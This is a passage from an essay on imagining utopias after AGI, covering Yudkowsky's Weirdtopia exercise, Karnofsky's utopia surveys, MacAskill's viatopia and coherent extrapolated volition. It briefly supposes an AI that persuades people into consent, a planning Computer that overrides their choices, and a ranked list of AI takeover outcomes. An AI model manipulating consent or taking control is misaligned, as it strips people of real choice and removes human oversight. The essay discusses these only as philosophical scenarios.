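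Yudkowsky's outlook also affected which questions he asked. His economic row contrasts free trade with regulation that protects big companies, so readers look for a third way to run a market. He included a row for technology but none for religion or raising children. Someone who cared most about those would have started with different questions, and might have been shocked by different things.

In his defence, Yudkowsky wasn't trying to get everyone to share his Utopia. He designed the story world in *Eutopia is Scary* so that it wouldn't suit him, partly because a world that suited him probably wouldn't suit other people as well. A socialist or a Catholic can do the same with their own Utopia and Dystopia. But this is only a partial answer, because a world that makes one libertarian uncomfortable needn't suit anybody else.

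In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) doubted that any set of laws of fun could suit everyone. Under Yudkowsky's ninth law, you shouldn't know exactly what improvements are coming, so that they arrive as pleasant surprises. Alicorn, who dislikes surprises, responded with a long typed scream. A commenter suggested a case in which she planned something enjoyable and it turned out even better than expected. She replied that she wouldn't mind that, but that it was no better than knowing beforehand how much she would enjoy it.

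She accepted that imagining a shocking better world was useful for fiction and as a thought exercise, but pointed out that nobody builds houses to be shocking. She liked comfort, and her own house was the right way up, with the plumbing in the bathrooms and not on the roof. She expected culture to change radically, but thought it a bad idea to make the future frightening on purpose. Yudkowsky had already agreed with part of this, since he didn't think you could build the future by asking how to scare yourself.

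Alicorn's preferences are also a problem for the Weirdtopia of secret science. She often just wants people to tell her things, and she wrote that if somebody else already knows the answer, her not knowing it is "something of a fake problem". A commenter on *Eutopia is Scary* had similarly argued that discovering the laws of nature may be especially fun, but not if people have already discovered them and hidden them again to make a game. People who feel this way would lose their textbooks and get little in return.

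Alicorn worried most that someone would program the laws into an AI, leaving people disappointed forever and aware of whose fault it was. Vladimir Nesov replied that the laws were meant to help readers notice what is wrong with proposed Utopias, not to serve as rules for an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. He said an AI would need a way of working out what the rules should be.

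Another commenter suggested adapting a world's rules to each person, so that someone who only wants to play the flute gets one at the start. This is harder with secret science. Yudkowsky's seventeenth law says that a shortcut past a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to use the shortcut. Alicorn rejected that law too, but if Yudkowsky was right about people like himself, giving her a textbook could make scientific discovery feel less real to her neighbours.

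## What can the exercise add to thinking about life after AGI?

Yudkowsky left five rows unfinished in *Building Weirdtopia*, and the cognitive one is mostly about AI. In its Utopia, very powerful AIs hurt only people who have signed a consent form and clicked "Yes" three times. In its Dystopia, a badly designed AI has killed everyone. Yudkowsky also offered milder Dystopias, in which people with brain implants hate people without them, or the implants drive their owners mad.

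Both columns reflect the belief that powerful technology is good as long as people freely choose what it does to them. The consent form is a joke, but getting real consent would be difficult, because an AI far cleverer than you could probably persuade you to click "Yes" as often as it liked. Yudkowsky also didn't say what the AIs do the rest of the time, or whether they run anything.

One reader's answer to the economic row, which borrows from Isaac Asimov, would work well as the missing third column here. A Computer plans the whole economy and knows best. You are free to ignore its advice, but it has already predicted whether you will and adjusted its plans so that you get the best result anyway. The Computer doesn't force or hurt anybody, but a libertarian would still hate it because refusing makes no difference. If you reject this world, you have to say that you want your choices to matter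 even when they leave you worse off. Readers of Yudkowsky's Utopia don't have to decide whether they want this, because he let them assume that free choices turn out well.

### What the AI companies leave out

Public talk about good AI futures seldom reaches such questions. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes what its author calls the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus. When Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Elon Musk describes AI going well, he typically mentions cured diseases, plentiful energy, better education and less work. The survey's author wants all of these too, but doubts that AI could cure cancer and leave everything else alone, because someone would push further. People would still have to settle who governs, and they would still compete for positional goods such as status, which one person can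 gain only if another loses.

An organiser of a workshop on the same subject wrote more bluntly, in *summary of our workshop on post agi outcomes*, that the best plan anyone has still seems to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats AI companies' visions of the future as claims to authority. Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". According to the paper, this makes the people building that future seem to be acting for humanity rather than for a firm, and the way companies tell the story keeps people from imagining any other. If that is right, an exercise that requires people to imagine another future would help, even if the result is fairly poor. Someone who had borrowed their Utopia from an AI company would have to find one of the company's assumptions and deny it.

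The survey's author also distinguishes visions of a destination from visions of a process, or "generator". One destination is a cosmic bargain, in which humanity accepts a limited share of the universe and its AI successors let it survive there. Liberal pluralism is a process in which communities live as they like, nobody may impose their values on anyone else, and anyone can leave. Unlike a destination, which is useful only if we reach it, a process can work even if it leads somewhere unfamiliar.

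Secret science and nearly all the worlds that readers came up with describe only a destination. According to the survey, most visions leave out the dangerous period before people get there, when AI is advancing and it is unsettled who will hold power. This is even more true of Weirdtopias, because Yudkowsky never asked how people would reach them. They make bad plans, but they can still show the assumptions in other people's plans.

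### Life without paid work

Work is a good subject to try. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of his *Deep Utopia*, calls most earlier utopias "shallow", because their inhabitants still have problems such as scarcity and sickness and just handle them better. He wanted to know what would be left to do if technology solved everything. Suppose, then, that AI does all the paid work:

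| Utopia | Dystopia | Weirdtopia |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a generous share of what the machines produce and spends the day on friends, sport and art | A few owners keep nearly everything, and everyone else lives on charity | Machines provide food, housing and medicine for all, but the law forbids them to cook dinner. Each street draws lots for a cook, nobody can pay to get out of it, and if the cook stays at home the neighbours eat cold rations |

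The first two columns differ in who gets the money, and both fit the belief that people who lose their jobs mainly lose their wages. The third column does not fit this belief, because it is based on the idea that they would also miss having other people rely on them. It goes against the common belief that nobody should have to do a job that a machine can do better. The argument for it is that comfortable people may still be miserable if it makes no difference to anyone whether they get up in the morning.

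The law would do some harm, because many dinners would be bad and some people would dread their turn. The more serious objection is that the neighbours don't need a cook, since the machines could make a better dinner in minutes and everyone knows it. So the row raises the question of whether people want to be useful or only to feel useful, and whether a need created by law is enough for either.

Karnofsky imagined a world where nobody has to work for food or medical care, but people still have careers in art, entertainment, games and science, or do repairs and promotion for people in those fields. He expected some readers to object that they wanted to do something more meaningful, like saving lives. He answered that most people don't do that today, and that those who do aren't noticeably happier. This is a fair answer about saving lives, but people also depend on workers who don't save lives,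 such as bus drivers.

Tomasz, the reader who imagined the Middle East at war over sexual fetishes, also filled in the economic row. In his world the market is so efficient that nobody has to work, yet people work harder and longer than ever. They feel inadequate if they don't earn more than their peers, and they spend most of the money making their 3D avatars look better than other people's. This is hard to call an improvement, but Tomasz had noticed in 2009 that abundance doesn't end competition for status.

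### How people rate utopias

Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people to find out which utopias they like, as he reported in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*. He took the most appealing descriptions he could find in existing writing, added some of his own, and had people rate them through Positly, an online survey service. No description averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale.

Respondents gave the highest score to a world where people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else, and technology lets everyone afford what they want. This surprised Karnofsky because the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. His government-centered utopia scored very badly. Respondents rated single features much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each scored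 4.5 or higher.

These results may help explain why AI executives talk about curing cancer. People agree that particular evils should go, but disagree about what the rest of society should be like. However, a utopia that everybody finds mediocre can get the same average score as one that half the respondents love and half detest. A Weirdtopia should also get low scores from anyone who shares its author's values, so a low score wouldn't tell us much about it.

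Karnofsky thought that utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, and much of what people enjoy in their work and friendships involves some difficulty. They sound homogeneous because any way of life appeals only to some people, and it seems totalitarian when everyone in the utopia lives that way. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, and they notice when these are missing. He found that nearly every sentence in a summary of *Walden Two* described an improvement, but he still pictured fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it was all for.

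Weirdtopias can be alien, as Yudkowsky meant secret science to be, but they tend to be more homogeneous than other utopias because their authors usually shock readers with a custom that everyone follows. A commenter named Roko noticed this in 2009. The others kept writing about what "people" would do, but he thought people able to modify their own minds might split into something like ten million groups, each with its own preferences.

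Karnofsky's own solution was to offer a range of utopias. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, which is an improvement but not very exciting. The next steps also remove other diseases, hunger and violence. Later steps remove the need to work, and then make people much calmer and less jealous through meditation and similar practices. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people consider a Dystopia. He hoped readers would find some point on the range that suited them.

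Secret science is hard to place on this range. It is conservative in that it needs no new technology and would leave most of daily life unchanged, but it offends people who would happily accept much bigger changes. Karnofsky's range is about how much of present life a utopia changes, whereas the exercise is about which of your beliefs that utopia contradicts.

He also imagined a waiting room with doors to several of these worlds, to which anyone can add another. You choose a door and how you will later reconsider your choice. For example, you might forget that the waiting room exists and find yourself back there after ten years. This would suit secret science well, because people who wanted to discover gravity could forget their physics and go in, while Alicorn kept her textbooks somewhere else. It would also make the idea less shocking, since what people do behind their own door is more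 like a hobby than a new morality.

### Apes and bananas

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided visions of utopia into concrete and sublime ones. A concrete utopia describes life in specific, human terms, often with slightly different rules about property or sex. Carlsmith worried that such a world was too small, not that it sounded unappealing. He quoted Bostrom's story of great apes who debate whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas as an advantage. We can have all the bananas we want, but an ape who looked forward only to that would have missed almost everything about being human.

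A sublime utopia avoids the mistake because it is described as far beyond us, but the description may end up with no content. Carlsmith compared it to defining heaven as a union with God that a finite mind can't comprehend. That definition leaves out details people might complain about, such as hymns, but it also gives them little to get excited about. To avoid this problem, he took the best moments people have had and imagined going much further in the same direction.

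Weirdtopias mostly have the banana problem too. A future with secret science would offend many scientists, but the people in it would still have our brains and our curiosity. An ape who tried the exercise might suggest hiding the bananas so that everyone could enjoy finding one. He would have learned that apes like looking for food as well as eating it, but he still wouldn't have thought of music.

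Readers had the best chance of doing better in the cognitive row, where they could imagine changes to minds as well as customs. One imagined that thinking becomes so easy that nobody values it, and people climb into enormous cuddle piles with artificial cats to feel the warmth. Tomasz imagined that efficient search and prediction markets make all knowledge so easy to get that the schools shut down. Brain implants do the mathematics, and everyone learns all about some hobby that nobody has explored yet. Both answers still offer more of what we already enjoy. Another commenter argued that we can't imagine a Weirdtopia, because six billion people living as software and rewriting themselves would come up with things we aren't clever enough to understand. He may well be right, but that would return us to the sublime utopia and leave us nothing to discuss.

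Carlsmith thought a real utopia would be strange, but that if we fully understood it, we would recognise in it the things we already love. This gives the exercise some value, because you can't make a case for a shocking world without appealing to something you care about.

### Leaving the destination open

Carlsmith also thought that working out the details of utopia was a task for a much wiser and safer species, and that we should protect the possibility of one. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar proposal in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compared it to the higher ground that lost travellers should look for even if they don't know where they are going.

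MacAskill's argument begins much as Yudkowsky's does. Many of the utopias that people have written since Plato look like dystopias to us, and MacAskill concluded that "any utopia we design today would look abhorrent" to our more enlightened descendants. Yudkowsky expected a good future to frighten people now, and he responded by trying to imagine stranger futures. MacAskill thinks we should instead stop aiming at a particular future.

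MacAskill wants to keep the big picture in view rather than just solve the most urgent problems one at a time, because AI far better than any human will bring many huge problems at once. Someone has to decide, for example, whether to speed up and cure diseases sooner or slow down and become wiser first. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very little risk of catastrophe. People should also be able to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time.

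Weirdtopias are a good way to check whether a list like this keeps the options open. If everyone learns physics, nobody can discover it for themselves, so a society that spreads scientific knowledge as widely as possible rules out secret science, unless people are prepared to forget what they've learned. Abundance would also make it harder to have Daniel Franke's world, where people admire anyone who can live on almost nothing. It may still be right to give up these options, especially if knowledge and wealth save lives.

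Others have objected to viatopia on political grounds. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends markets and democracy for the far future, on the view that most of the usual arguments for them will still hold after advanced AI and the settlement of space. It criticises viatopia as "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises a related problem. A society that wants to keep its options open may have to make the rules that protect them almost impossible to change, and those rules would then be the kind of permanent commitment it was trying to avoid. One reader of MacAskill's essay asked for examples of actions that viatopia would recommend but that solving problems one by one would not.

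Yudkowsky had already proposed another way to avoid choosing a destination, called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agree. It would need strong agreement to act, but less to rule something out. If it couldn't find enough agreement, it should stop in a way everyone could see. Yudkowsky also wanted safeguards such as a "Last Judge", who could veto the result. MacAskill would leave most of the reflection to people, but the two proposals could be combined if people reflected for a long time and then decided how to set up the AI.

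Critics of CEV point out that its programmers would have enormous influence, because they choose where the process starts and whose wishes count. It is also hard to check that the AI has worked out what we would really want and not something slightly different. Some of the 2009 commenters joked about this. In one answer, CEV requires men and women to live apart, and in another it "dictates orgasmium", turning everyone into matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, and everyone willingly agrees. Both worlds run on "FAIth", a pun on "friendly AI", which people without it can't understand and people with it don't need explained.

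If a good future would shock us, a Last Judge with present-day values will probably veto some good results. A judge who is used to being shocked and approves those results may also approve one caused by a programming error. Practice with Weirdtopias might teach a judge to tell disgust from a sound objection, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### The word since 2025

This doesn't show that Yudkowsky's exercise has much influenced people who write about life after AGI. LessWrong's list of posts that link to *Building Weirdtopia* includes Carlsmith's 2021 essay and one post each from 2022, 2023 and 2025, but none from 2026. The list would miss anyone who used the word "weirdtopia" without a link. Still, MacAskill could easily have reached a similar premise by reading old utopias.

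*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, posted on 27 September 2025, sorts possible futures into twelve categories using a tree of mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI takes over and whether people are better off than today. It then ranks the categories from "ASI Eutopia" down to one in which an AI deliberately maximises human suffering. The post mentions Weirdtopia once, as a source of bizarre possibilities that might not fit any category. In a footnote, the author acknowledges that Yudkowsky meant that an ideal future would seem strange, but adds that many bad futures would probably look just as odd.

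The author was right to expect trouble with the categories. Asimov's Computer would presumably count as "AI takeover with positive externalities", which ranks seventh, below a world whose AI is controlled by the company that built it. So the ranking depends partly on who is in charge, not only on how well people live. A commenter brought up *Friendship is Optimal*, a story in which an AI moves humanity into a virtual world of cartoon ponies. The commenter would also have ranked it seventh, but thought it could count as tyranny, the death of everyone, or a world whose inhabitants would rather be dead.
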